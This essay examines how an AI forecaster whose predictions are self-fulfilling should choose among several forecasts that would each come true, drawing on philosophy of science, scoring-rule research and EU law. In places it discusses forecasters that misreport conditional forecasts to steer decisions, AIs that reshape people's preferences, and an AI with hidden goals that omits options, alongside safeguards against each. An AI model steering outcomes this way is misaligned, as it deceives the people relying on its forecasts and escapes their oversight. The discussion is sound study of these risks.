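| Even-handed set (from 0.1 to 0.9) | about 0.41 |

The smallest set roughly halves her chances compared with silence. The even-handed set barely changes them, and neither gets her anywhere near 0.9.

Heitzig distinguishes three senses of "unbiased". A rule is *agency-neutral* if it leaves the system nothing to select. It is *value-symmetric* if it favours neither high nor low probabilities, so that asking about failure instead of success would give the mirror-image answer. It is *even-handed* if the answer includes every self-fulfilling probability. The smallest set is unbiased in the first two senses but not always in the third. Heitzig calls the choice between it and the even-handed set "a real modelling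 decision" between saying as little as possible and treating all self-fulfilling probabilities alike.

The lowest-number rule gave opposite results for "run" and "no run". Value symmetry solves this problem by treating success and failure as interchangeable labels. The founder doesn't see them that way, nor do depositors see a run and a calm week that way, and Heitzig doesn't claim that they do. The construction is meant to remove discretion, and it does that well as long as the AI's estimates of f are honest and good. Good estimates may be hard to get because the AI only sees what follows from the announcement it actually made, which Heitzig lists among the open questions.

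For the investment forecast, choosing the smallest set has the same weakness as starting from the present. Suppose the answer must be an interval, and that investors who hear a range respond no more strongly than they would to some single number inside it. The smallest acceptable interval then runs from 0.55, the share if the AI says nothing, to 0.6, and announcing it leads to 0.6. If the share without an announcement were 0.45, the interval would run from 0.4 to 0.45, and announcing it would lead to 0.4.

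The even-handed interval runs from 0.4 to 0.9 in both cases, but its effect depends on how investors read a range. If they act on the midpoint, 0.65, region A gets 0.6. If they cautiously act on the lower end, it gets 0.4. If they act on the upper end, it gets 0.9. The AI has declined to choose an outcome, but a designer who has studied how investors read ranges knows which one will follow.

### Drawing lots

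A public lottery is simpler. The AI lists the fixed points, a machine outside its control draws one, and the AI announces it. Investors hear only the number drawn, so it comes true, as any announced fixed point would. This removes the AI's discretion, provided the AI can't leave fixed points off the list.

A lottery with equal chances of announcing 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 gives region A an average welfare of (4 + 7 + 10)/3 = 7 and region B an average of (4 + 3 + 1)/3 ≈ 2.67. Announcing 0.6 outright gives them 7 and 3, so the lottery is on average no better for region A and worse for region B. Anyone who judges lotteries by average welfare should reject this one, even without a view on how to weigh the two regions against each other.

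Random choice does even worse in the bank case. If the AI picks among forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% with equal probability, a run happens 53% of the time. Depositors would not accept that risk for the sake of neutrality when a forecast of 10% is available.

"Equal chances" also needs a definition. The AI could draw one of the three fixed points at random, each with a chance of one in three. Or it could draw any number from 0 to 1 at random and announce the share that would follow from it. Half of all numbers lead to 0.4, a quarter lead to 0.6, and a quarter lead to 0.9. Region B has a reason to prefer this second procedure, because it raises region B's average welfare to 3 and lowers region A's to 6.25.

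Lotteries work best between outcomes that give different groups equally strong claims, such as two forecasts that mirror each other. A coin toss then gives both groups the same welfare on average, and neither can complain about the procedure. A coin toss also makes some sense in the investment case if a harm filter has removed the 0.9 forecast. Tossing a coin to choose between the 0.4 and 0.6 forecasts gives the regions 5.5 and 3.5 on average, and neither forecast alone would be better for both regions. But the argument for tossing a coin relies on the fairness principle that people with equal claims deserve equal chances, and somebody has to judge that the claims are equal.

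### Giving people conditional forecasts

The AI could also leave the choice to people. It would say what would happen under each possible action, rather than what will happen, and the person in charge would decide.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to any patient whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast can be right, because a forecast above 70% triggers the care and lowers the risk to 20%, while any other forecast leaves the risk at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which denies the patient extra care and leads to the highest death rate. A pair of conditional forecasts, "90% without extra care, 20% with it", gives the hospital the information it needs.

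Honest conditional forecasts are hard to get because a forecaster can improve its score by misreporting one action's chances, which steers people towards another action whose result is easier to predict. In an example Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, one action succeeds 50% of the time, another succeeds 25% of the time, and the decision-maker wants success. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If it reports honestly, the decision-maker picks the first action and the expected score is about −0.69. If it falsely reports that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker picks the second, and the expected score rises to about −0.56 because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

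Othman and Sandholm proved that with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the decision-maker takes the action they most prefer. Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and scores each one relative to the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision towards a more predictable action, because its rivals' forecasts become easier too. The decision-maker uses the most favourable forecast for each action, then picks the action that looks best. If a forecaster exaggerates, a more honest rival can outscore it. Hudson proves that if the forecasters know the true probabilities, the decision-maker takes their preferred action in every equilibrium.

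Hudson also trained models in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models that competed in this way became more accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Without competition, models learned to steer the decision, and the results levelled off earlier.

The method deliberately keeps values out of the scoring. Because it treats all outcomes alike, nobody has to write down a full set of preferences for the AI, which Hudson describes as a famously hard part of alignment. The decision-maker supplies the preferences instead, with honest forecasts "putting the onus on us" to use the information wisely. Hudson's theorem assumes a single decision-maker who can rank all the outcomes.

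The investment case has no such person. Thousands of investors each decide where to put their own money, and none of them can choose the share. The AI could publish the full list and note that 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 would each come true if everyone expected it. This would be honest, and more open than announcing only one, but investors would still have to guess which number the others will act on. They might settle on the first in the list, the middle one, or whichever a popular newspaper puts in its headline. Góis and colleagues also worry that people may ignore a message with several scenarios because it is too complicated.

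If a government reads the list and announces 0.6 as its target, the government, rather than the AI, has to deal with the conflict between the regions. That may well be appropriate, depending on who ought to choose. The choice still requires a value judgment, but a person or an institution now makes it openly, and the AI has no discretion as long as its conditional forecasts are honest.

### Rules that mention no values

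Many of these rules never refer to anyone's welfare, and some of them fully determine which forecast the AI announces. In that sense they are free of values. A line of code that returns the lowest number, for example, contains no hidden theory of justice. It is harder to say whether anyone can defend adopting such a rule without appealing to values.

Safety is a partial defence of these rules. If an AI might have hidden goals, it is wise to give it nothing to choose, and people who disagree about the two regions can agree on that. But many fixed rules would meet this need. In the investment case, the lowest-number rule announces 0.4, retraining from a share of 0.55 settles on 0.6, and minimising squared error for a random dollar selects 0.9. All three deny the AI discretion, and none takes welfare into account. If a resident of region B asks why the designers adopted the third rule and not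 the first, the designers need a further reason. They could say that predictable outcomes are worth having, that people's existing plans deserve respect, or that everyone should have an equal chance, but each of these is a value judgment.

Designers could commit to a rule before anyone knows which cases will come up, which would protect against favouritism towards region A. But the rule's general tendencies are still easy to foresee. Rules that reward accuracy favour extreme outcomes, and rules that start from the present favour whoever is already ahead. Calling a rule fair because nobody knew whom it would help is also a judgment about fairness, and the people the rule regularly hurts may dispute it.

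A rule needs no such defence if there is only one fixed point, or if every plausible rule selects the same one, because the choice of rule then doesn't affect the outcome. If the stakes are tiny, convenience is reason enough to choose a rule, as when chess organisers break a tie alphabetically, though someone still has to judge that the stakes are tiny.

A designer can also avoid a value judgment by never looking at what the rule does, but only until somebody points out that it sends 90% of the country's new investment to region A. The designer can then keep the rule or change it, and the absence of region B from the code is not a reason to do either.

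## Whose values should decide

A forecast of 0.9 sends most of the country's new investment to region A, so someone has to decide whether region A's gain is worth region B's loss. The AI could follow the wishes of the person who asked, everyone the forecast affects, its developer or a public authority. It could also apply an impartial moral standard. The AI's forecast here depends heavily on which of these it follows.

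| Who or what decides | Forecast | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Region A's government, as the user | 0.9 | Who asks |
| A majority of all residents | 0.9 or 0.4 | Which region has more voters |
| Both regions, by agreement | 0.6, or none | What happens if talks fail |
| The developer | Any of the three | The developer's own values |
| The national government | Any of the three | Whom the government answers to |
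| An impartial moral standard | Any of the three | Which standard |

### The people who ask and the people affected

Most AI products serve the user. This is usually reasonable, because users know what they want and often bear most of the consequences, as a patient does when choosing whether to believe in a placebo. Region A's government would want a forecast of 0.9. If it asks first and gets that answer, the AI cannot honestly tell region B's government 0.4 an hour later, because investors have already heard 0.9 and are acting on it. Serving the user would therefore mean serving whoever asked first, even though most of the people affected would never have asked.

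The residents of both regions could vote on the forecasts. If everyone votes for their own region's interest and the regions have equal numbers of voters, the result is a tie. With 51% of the voters in region A, 0.9 wins, and with 51% in region B, 0.4 wins, so a small difference in population moves half of the country's new investment. Letting people rank the forecasts doesn't help much. Suppose region A has 51 voters and region B has 49, and a first choice earns two points and a second choice one. Then 0.9 gets 102 points, 0.4 gets 98, and the compromise, 0.6, narrowly loses with 100. Neither method takes account of how much each side has at stake.

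The regions could instead bargain, with each able to refuse. The outcome then depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Suppose the AI would stay silent, leaving the share at 0.55, where welfare lies on a straight line between its values at 0.4 and 0.6. Welfare would then be 6.25 in region A and 3.25 in region B. Region A would refuse 0.4, region B would refuse 0.6 and 0.9, and the AI would say nothing. If the AI would instead choose among the three forecasts at random with equal probability, neither region would have a reason to refuse 0.6, and this would be true of no other forecast. Compared with the random choice, 0.6 is better for region B and no worse on average for region A. Bargaining can therefore reach the compromise, but someone has to decide beforehand what happens if the regions don't agree.

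### Developers, governments and moral standards

One reason to let the developer decide is that it will make some choice anyway, since an AI that publishes one number needs code or training that settles which. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that systems whose predictions steer the world place new responsibilities on developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers. But being responsible for an effect doesn't give the developer a right to choose it. Nobody in region B elected the developer, and being able to switch to another AI is little help to someone harmed by what this one tells other customers.

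Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Both ask models in general terms to be honest, serve users, avoid harm and respect people's ability to make up their own minds. These principles are too general to settle the investment forecast. Forecasts of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 would all be honest, because each would come true if announced. Serving the user favours whichever region asked. Avoiding harm rules out 0.9 if harm means very low welfare for one region, or 0.4 if it means low total welfare. Respect for people's judgment is a reason to disclose the other self-fulfilling forecasts, but the AI still has to announce one. The developer would have to add a rule for ranking the two regions' claims or name somebody else to rank them.

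A national government has a better claim to rank them. Voters in both regions can remove it, courts can hold it to equal-treatment laws, and it can tax region A to compensate region B, which no forecaster can do. Governments and central banks already try to shape events by what they say. *Performative Paternalism* (Ortmann, 2025) mentions Mario Draghi, who as president of the European Central Bank supposedly saved the euro with a 2012 speech promising to do "whatever it takes". People generally accept this because managing expectations is part of a central bank's job.

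A public authority is a bad choice when its own position is at stake. If an election forecast had two fixed points, one in which the government wins and one in which it loses, a government allowed to choose between them could keep itself in office. A forecast can also affect people outside the authority's jurisdiction. If region B had been a neighbouring country, region A's government would have had no mandate from the people who lose.

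An impartial moral standard does not favour any region or officeholder, so it excludes arguments such as "0.9, because I live in region A". But maximising the total, the minimum and the Nash product are all impartial standards, and each gives a different forecast. An impartial standard can therefore guide and constrain a decision-maker, but someone still has to choose which standard to use.

### When values are supposed to stay out of science

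Under what philosophers call the *value-free ideal*, moral and political values should play no part in judging what the evidence supports. This might seem to give scientists a simple answer, that forecasters should report the facts and let others supply the values.

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments. Evidence almost never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner argued, for example, that we should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel made a similar case in 1960, and Heather Douglas later extended it to many choices of method.

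Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that a scientific law has too many uses for anyone to give a single estimate of the harm from wrongly accepting it. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (2025), find the same difficulty in a job centre that predicts long-term unemployment. Overestimating a woman's risk could deny her a training place if policy-makers reserve places for people at moderate risk, while underestimating it could do so if they train those at highest risk. A modeller who doesn't know which policy they will choose cannot tell which mistake to guard against.

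Rudner's argument has a larger gap when forecasts are self-fulfilling, because it rests on the consequences of being wrong, and none of the three investment forecasts is wrong. Hempel saw no reason to guard against the consequences of correctly accepting a hypothesis, and Douglas held that scientists should not slant their advice because of the consequences of an accurate claim. Zezulka and Genin point out that considerations of error therefore give no guidance about harmful forecasts that make themselves true. Douglas had limited the argument to the natural sciences partly for this reason. Anyone who wants to bring values into the choice between 0.4 and 0.9 needs a different argument.

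If choosing a forecast requires values, they need not be the forecaster's own. Andrew Schroeder argues in *Democratic Values* (2021) that when scientists must appeal to values, they should use those of the public or its representatives. In Schroeder's view, disclosing their own values isn't enough to give people who don't share them a reason to trust the results. On this view, an AI developer in the investment case who privately favours equality should still announce 0.9 if a fairly elected parliament, after hearing both regions, has decided to put growth first.

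Schroeder's approach requires a democratic decision about which of several forecasts to announce, and parliaments rarely make one. A developer who instead infers the public's values from opinion polls has a lot of freedom in choosing the polls. A majority can also be unjust. But an elected body that has heard both regions is answerable for its mistakes in a way that a developer following its own conscience is not, which is a strong reason to prefer Schroeder's approach when such a body can act.

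### Whether a forecaster may aim at an outcome

The recent dispute about influential forecasts grew out of the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, Van Basshuysen, White, Khosrowi and Frisch (2021) examined an Imperial College London model that may have influenced scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour. They argued that such influence can spoil a model's predictions, but that a model can also succeed by changing the course of the epidemic. They compared the modellers with a doctor who warns a patient about heart disease, and whom nobody would fault if the patient took up exercise and avoided a heart attack.

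The four philosophers thought that people could praise a model's good effects afterwards, but that modellers should not build or choose a model to produce those effects.

Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard replied in 2022 that influencing outcomes "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". They argue that people in a democracy need models to give them accurate estimates of a policy's benefits and harms, so that they can decide whether it is worthwhile. Reasonable people disagreed about this for measures such as social distancing. A modeller who publishes an unlikely worst case to frighten people into staying at home makes that decision for them without consulting their values.

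*Austinian model evaluation* (van Basshuysen 2023) gives the best reply. Some scientists openly use models to change things. Economists design auctions that raise money for governments, assign pupils to schools and match organ donors with patients, and the test of their models is whether the new arrangement works. Influence also need not distort anyone's judgment. A minister can compare the projected results of two policies before adopting either, when the projections have not yet changed anything. A person who reads that the risk of infection depends on how many others are vaccinated can weigh the risk correctly when deciding, even if the modeller published the figure to encourage vaccination. Exaggerating the risk would be wrong because it would deceive people, not because it would influence them.

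Part of the disagreement is about what counts as influence. In *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, Ortmann separates statements that have any effect at all from those whose effects change how well they describe their subject. A doctor's statement that "if you exercise, you will live longer" has effects, but it is equally true whether or not the patient exercises. A public forecast of 0.9, however, is true because investors heard it, so defending the doctor's advice does little to defend choosing 0.9.

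Both sides' arguments change when every available forecast influences investors. Winsberg and Harvard's rule forbids making a forecast in order to influence people, but not the influence itself, so a forecaster could obey it by choosing a forecast at random or staying silent. Winsberg and Harvard's worry about bad estimates largely disappears, since any of the three fixed points would give investors an accurate figure, but their worry about democracy remains. Van Basshuysen's ban on deception also remains sound, but all three forecasts satisfy it. In van Basshuysen's examples, the people who weigh the costs and benefits also make the decision. In the investment case, investors decide but the residents of region B bear the cost, so giving investors accurate information does not answer the residents' complaint.

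The rule about judging effects only in hindsight is harder to defend. Ortmann remarks that nobody can aim today to go to bed early yesterday, so a purpose that applies only afterwards is hardly a purpose. A forecaster who can foresee that a forecast of 0.9 will leave region B with a welfare of 1 does not become neutral by deliberately not thinking about it.

### Removing the influence or judging it

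In *Managing Performative Models* (2023), Donal Khosrowi, who had co-written the pandemic paper, contrasts the two approaches that Góis and colleagues discuss: making predictions accurate by allowing for people's reactions, and judging models by their effects. Like them, he objects that preferring accuracy also means choosing an outcome.

Zezulka and Genin give a medical example that resembles Hudson's intensive-care unit. Pneumonia patients with asthma used to die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on those records rates them as low risk, and if doctors respond by sending them home, more of them die. A published prediction of moderate risk could prove correct, but only because doctors would then give these patients an intermediate level of care.

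Khosrowi suggests a principle called *orthogonality*, which says that modellers' choices should stay the same if their opinions about which social outcomes are desirable change. A programmer who moved from region B to region A, and started hoping for 0.9, should not produce a different forecast. Ortmann objects that modellers who follow the principle put accuracy and other scientific virtues ahead of people's welfare, which is also a value judgment. The objection is fair against anyone who treats the principle as a complete answer. In the investment case, all three forecasts are equally accurate, so the principle selects none of them. It is more useful for ruling out the modeller's private preference as the basis for the decision. An institution that gives the decision to someone else can satisfy both Khosrowi and Schroeder.

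### How deliberate influence can wrong people

*Performative Paternalism* separates four complaints that critics of deliberate influence tend to run together.

- Forecasters may hide what they are doing, by presenting an attempt to steer people as a plain prediction.
- They may take on a role that belongs to someone else, such as a minister.
- They may misdescribe the subject, for example by making an avoidable outcome look inevitable.
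- They may bring about an outcome that some of the people affected reject.

An AI that announced 0.9 without comment would be open to all four complaints. If it added that 0.4 and 0.6 would also have come true, and that parliament had asked for 0.9, only the last would remain. Region B would still lose, but nobody would have misled its residents or taken over their government's decision. Honest explanation and a proper mandate address much of what seems sinister about steering, although the explanation could change how investors react.

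Ortmann's main argument concerns cases where a forecast is already doing harm. Economists often describe climate policy as a tragedy of the commons, in which every country does best by continuing to pollute whatever the others do. If governments believe this and give up on cooperation, their belief helps make the description true. Scholars who realise this can keep using the model, say nothing or replace it with another. Each option affects how countries behave, and nobody can obtain the consent of everyone concerned. Ortmann concludes that since the scholars must do one of the three, at least one must be justified, even though it means deciding for other people.

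Ortmann's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a forecaster can escape responsibility by carrying on as before. As Ortmann accepts, it does not establish which option is justified. Ortmann also sets aside the option of openly explaining the effect, partly because the summary of a climate report has no room for an explanation, but an AI answering questions usually has room.

Paternalism is also an odd name for what happens to region B. By Ortmann's definition, people act paternalistically if they decide for others without their consent in order to make them better off. A forecast of calm that saves depositors from their own panic fits this definition, but a forecast of 0.9 sacrifices region B for the sake of region A. Even someone who accepts paternalism would need a separate justification for that forecast.

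### Power over what people believe

The same forecast matters far more from some sources than from others. *Performative Power in Science* (van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that a forecast's power to change its subject depends on its reach (how many people hear it), its acceptance (how many believe it) and its relevance (whether it bears on what they do). One can measure this power by how far the forecast moves the outcome. Without a forecast, the share in the investment case would be 0.55. Announcing 0.6 moves it by 0.05, announcing 0.4 by 0.15 and announcing 0.9 by 0.35. The average movement across every number from 0 to 1 that the AI might announce is 0.175. For a blogger whom no investor reads, it would be zero.

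Van Basshuysen thinks great power is acceptable if the forecast's quality matches it. The danger is *concentrated* power, where a poor result becomes highly influential. In 2010, for example, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with public debt above 90% of national income tend to have shrinking economies. Governments used this result to justify spending cuts, and other economists published similar results that reinforced its influence, before the graduate student Thomas Herndon and two co-authors found a spreadsheet error and several flaws in the method.

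This standard catches bad forecasts with a wide audience, but not those of the investment AI, which are accurate whichever one it announces. Bringing in more and different voices is also harder, because two trusted forecasters who announced different fixed points could both turn out wrong. Competition between forecasters helps expose errors, but there are no errors to expose when the competing forecasts are all fixed points.

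Van Basshuysen divides responsibility for a forecast's effects between scientists and institutions. Scientists are responsible for the quality of their forecasts and for avoiding seriously harmful effects that they can foresee. Universities, journals, the press and political institutions share responsibility for how much power a forecast gains, because one scientist can rarely control that. An AI developer controls much of a forecast's reach and some of its acceptance, because it decides how widely to release a system and how confidently the system speaks. It should therefore carry more of the responsibility than a lone epidemiologist whose graph ends up on the evening news.

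Van Basshuysen mentions two possible sources of legitimacy for forecasts that create winners and losers. Forecasters could pursue aims that the public has endorsed democratically, or they could act as representatives who are allowed to make some decisions on the public's behalf. Acting as a representative would let a developer choose 0.6 without a parliamentary vote, but representatives normally have to answer to the people they represent. Democratically endorsed aims are the safer basis for a company that region B's residents did not choose and cannot dismiss. Winsberg and Harvard (2024), in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, consider involving members of the public more directly, by having them take part in the value judgments that go into a model.

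### Informing the people who decide

Zezulka and Genin give a practical reason for keeping the forecaster out of the choice. Suppose modellers at a job centre want to narrow the gap between men's and women's chances of finding work. They know that caseworkers in one city reserve training places for people at moderate risk, so they label more unemployed women there as moderate risk. This works until the caseworkers notice that the scores have drifted. The caseworkers assume that the true risks are higher than the scores and start giving places to people with low scores, who are more often men. The modellers lose both the caseworkers' trust and the result they wanted.

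Forecasts with values built into them also cannot help people who disagree about values. Zezulka and Genin would instead give caseworkers conditional forecasts of each person's chance of long-term unemployment with and without training. People who want to help the neediest and people who want the largest effect per training place can both use these figures, and may find that they would train the same people. In Swiss data, they found that training the people at highest risk narrowed the gender gap without raising overall unemployment, because those people tended to benefit most.

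The method assumes that publishing the two figures doesn't change them. That is reasonable when a caseworker reads them in an office and someone else teaches the course, but it fails when a crowd reads them. Ortmann imagines an economist who correctly says that a bank will collapse if 10% of its customers withdraw their money. If the statement frightens people, withdrawals by 5% may be enough. Giving investors a list of possible shares has the same problem.

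The two approaches can work together if different people get the information at different times. The AI would first tell a legitimate decision-maker that 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are all available and what each would mean for both regions. The decision-maker, who is not an investor, would choose, and the AI would then announce the choice and who made it. This keeps van Basshuysen's useful gap between weighing the options and feeling their effects, and it meets the objection that forecasters have no mandate. A leak could spoil this arrangement, and no parliament or minister could keep up with thousands of small forecasts a day. Developers would then need standing instructions from the decision-maker, who would still be making the choice only if those instructions were specific enough to distinguish 0.4 from 0.9.

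### When the forecast changes the people who judge it

All these proposals assume that the forecast doesn't change people's values. Some forecasts and classifications change the people they describe. The philosopher Ian Hacking wrote about people who were diagnosed with multiple personality disorder, came to identify with the diagnosis and changed how they behaved. Van Basshuysen discusses research on differences in cognitive ability between men and women, which could strengthen the stereotypes it investigates.

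Suppose that announcing a forecast of 0.9 for ten years turns region A into a great city. Its residents love the crowds and theatres, and the people who remain in region B come to prize quiet. Announcing 0.4 for ten years would instead have produced a country of medium-sized towns, whose residents find the idea of a giant city inhuman. In either case, a survey finds that 80% of people are glad things went as they did. Approval, like accuracy, then can't be used to choose between the forecasts, because each would pass the test once it had been announced.

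Philosophers call part of this problem *adaptive preferences*. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of a just society if those wants shrink to fit what people can get. The economist Amartya Sen has made the related point that people in lasting poverty may report being content because they have learned to expect little. Region B's residents might likewise call themselves satisfied at a welfare of 1.

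One response is to look at what people can do, such as find work or see a doctor, instead of what they say. This is a sensible check on the survey, but someone has to decide which abilities matter, and it can be insulting to tell people that their contentment doesn't count. The city-lovers of region A adapted to their circumstances, as everyone does, and the people of the medium-sized towns would adapt to theirs. Elster did not condemn all adaptation. He distinguished people who deliberately shape their wants from people whose wants change without their noticing. By that distinction, approval counts for more from residents who know that a forecast made region A the centre, and that it could have gone otherwise, than from residents who think geography decided it.

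In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues model an AI whose actions can change what people want. They show that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing people's preferences in ways those people may not want. An AI scored on surveys taken ten years later would have a reason to prefer whichever outcome made people easiest to please, even if everyone alive today would dread becoming like that.

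Using today's values removes that incentive, but it gives no say to people who grow up later, and it would count against any change that people learn to appreciate only by living through it. Using the values people would have had without the forecast brings back the problem of the baseline, since life at a share of 0.55 would also have shaped those values. The AI could insist on an outcome that people would endorse both before and after it happens, but there may not be one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what the AI should aim for when preferences change. Each either allowed influence that seems undesirable or was too cautious to be much use.

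Later opinions can still be informative if one allows for the direction of their bias. Living with 0.9 for ten years pushes people towards accepting it, so their approval is weak evidence that it was the right choice. If most of region B's residents still say it was wrong despite that pressure, their objection is much stronger evidence against it.

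## Who can challenge the choice

A builder in region B hears the AI forecast that region A will get 90% of the country's new investment. Her orders stop coming, and at the end of the year region A's share is 90%. If she complains, the AI's developer can truthfully show her that all the AI's forecasts were correct, even though she might have had a full order book if it had forecast 40%.

### A record with no errors

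An ordinary biased forecaster would be easier to challenge. Suppose a forecaster who favoured region A predicted 0.9 for a share that no forecast could influence, and the share came out at 0.55. The error would expose the bias within a year. A self-fulfilling forecast can be biased without producing such an error, because it helps bring about the outcome it predicts.

The builder can think of two explanations for region A's share of 0.9. Region A may be the better place to invest, so that its share would have been 0.9 whatever the AI announced. Or forecasts of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 may all have been able to come true, and the AI picked 0.9. Under either explanation, a forecast of 0.9 was certain to come true each year, so if she starts out thinking the two equally likely, she still will after ten years of correct forecasts. She could only tell them apart in a year with a different forecast.

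Fybish and Susnjak describe a medical version. A model predicts that a patient will probably die, the doctors switch from life-saving treatment to supportive care, and the patient dies. The family can't point to a visible error either. But a hospital has many patients, so its doctors could in principle keep treating some patients with poor forecasts and see how many survive. The country has only one investment share to observe each year, and testing the 0.4 forecast means announcing it, which moves half of the country's new investment.

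### What a challenger needs

To object effectively, the builder needs several things that the forecast itself doesn't give her:

- Notice that more than one forecast would have come true. Without it, she seems to be complaining about bad news.
- The list of those forecasts. If the only alternative to 0.9 had been 0.95, she would have no reason to want it.
- The predicted effects on each group. The shares alone don't tell her that region B's welfare would be 4 under a forecast of 0.4 and 1 under 0.9.
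- The rule that selected the forecast. She would answer a coin toss differently from a formula that maximises total welfare.
- A body that can change the rule or the forecast before release. Once investors have heard 0.9 and signed contracts, a ruling in her favour comes too late for that year.

The developer could supply everything on this list except the last item and still ignore her.

Researchers who study *contestable AI*, systems designed so that people can dispute what they do, have arrived at similar requirements. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues reviewed this work in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022) and found five recurring features: built-in safeguards, ways for people to control automated decisions, explanations, human review on request, and tools that let affected people or outsiders examine the system. Human review works well for a refused loan because the reviewer can still grant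 it. But investors can't unlearn a public forecast, so a procedure for forecasts has to rely more on safeguards and outside scrutiny before release.

To challenge the choice, the builder also needs to know why the Scaffold made it. Bengio and colleagues say that their system can return a probability together with the intermediate statements behind it. Those statements could show her why the Predictor expects a share of 0.9 if the Scaffold releases 0.9, but not why the Scaffold released 0.9 instead of 0.4. For that she needs the Scaffold's selection criteria, which Bengio and colleagues require to be explicit and audited.

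### Whether disclosure changes the outcome

In the investment case, 30% of the money goes to region A only if the forecast is at least 0.75. Suppose the AI announces 0.9 and adds that 0.4 and 0.6 would also have come true. This unsettles the investors behind a third of that 30%, and they put their money in region B instead. Region A's share is then 0.8, so the forecast of 0.9 is wrong.

The AI can correct for this by treating the whole message, including the list of alternatives, as the announcement and looking for a number that comes true when people hear all of it. Here 0.8 works, because it is still above 0.75 and the same third of those investors still defect. Disclosing the alternatives changes the outcome, but the AI can still forecast it correctly.

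If the list instead unsettled all of those investors, region A's share could not rise above 0.6, and no high forecast would come true. Region A's residents could then complain that disclosure had taken away their preferred outcome. Deciding how much to disclose can therefore also favour one group over another.

The developer could get round this by timing what it publishes. It could publish the rule well in advance, without any numbers, which would give region B time to object while revealing little to investors who can't calculate the fixed points themselves. It could publish the full file for each forecast, including the alternatives and their predicted effects, after investors have committed their money. The builder could then use last year's file to argue for a different rule next year. Learning from past files suits an annual forecast much better than a bank run, because the bank may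 not survive to be forecast again.

If a government chooses from the list confidentially before the forecast is released, representatives of both regions could take part and object. They would have to be few and closely supervised, since anyone who knows that the AI is about to announce 0.9 could profit by buying land in region A. The builder would then depend on someone else to object for her.

### Checking the rule and disputing it

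Suppose the developer's published rule is to announce the forecast with the largest total welfare, which is 0.9. An auditor can check whether the AI followed the rule, but many of region B's possible complaints concern more than compliance.

| Complaint | Can an auditor settle it? |
|---|---|
| The AI found 0.4 but left it off the list | Yes, by repeating the search |
| The code selected something other than the largest total | Yes, from the code and its logs |
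| Region B fares worse under 0.9 than the AI predicted | Largely, because people can measure what happens |
| Region B would fare better under 0.4 than the AI predicted | Only indirectly, because 0.4 never happens |
| The largest total is the wrong rule | No |

Auditing is still very useful. It would catch an AI that secretly left out fixed points to steer the outcome, which safety researchers worry about. Auditors can also compare the AI's estimates with those of independent economists, or with the AI's record in smaller markets where forecasts have varied more.

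But the builder's main complaint is about the rule itself. An audit confirming that the AI followed the rule doesn't help her, and may hurt her if the public takes it as proof that the outcome was fair. She needs a hearing before a body with the authority to change the rule, for example by replacing the total with the minimum. Region A's residents would need the same right, because the new rule would send the country to 0.4. An audit can't settle who should have that authority, because that is a question of legitimacy.

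### Two European rights

European law already gives people some rights to challenge automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes about them without meaningful human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Austrian labour organisation AK Europa (2026) describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract. Under those two exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

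The wording may change. The European Commission proposed a looser version in November 2025, but the Council, which represents the member states, dropped that proposal in its first compromise draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The Council's presidency then proposed a milder amendment in April 2026. According to its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the text keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions, and clarifies that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

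The Council agreed its negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The two sides can negotiate only after that, so the original Article 22 is still the law in December 2026.

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself count as a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. So Article 22 of the GDPR may apply even to a forecaster that only predicts and leaves others to act. But a credit score is about a particular person, while the investment forecast is about a region, and the AI may have used no personal data about the builder. She lost her orders through thousands of decisions by investors who have never heard of her.

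Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* provides the other right, which is to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. A person has this right when an organisation makes a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The annex covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but the right does not extend to its critical infrastructure systems. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

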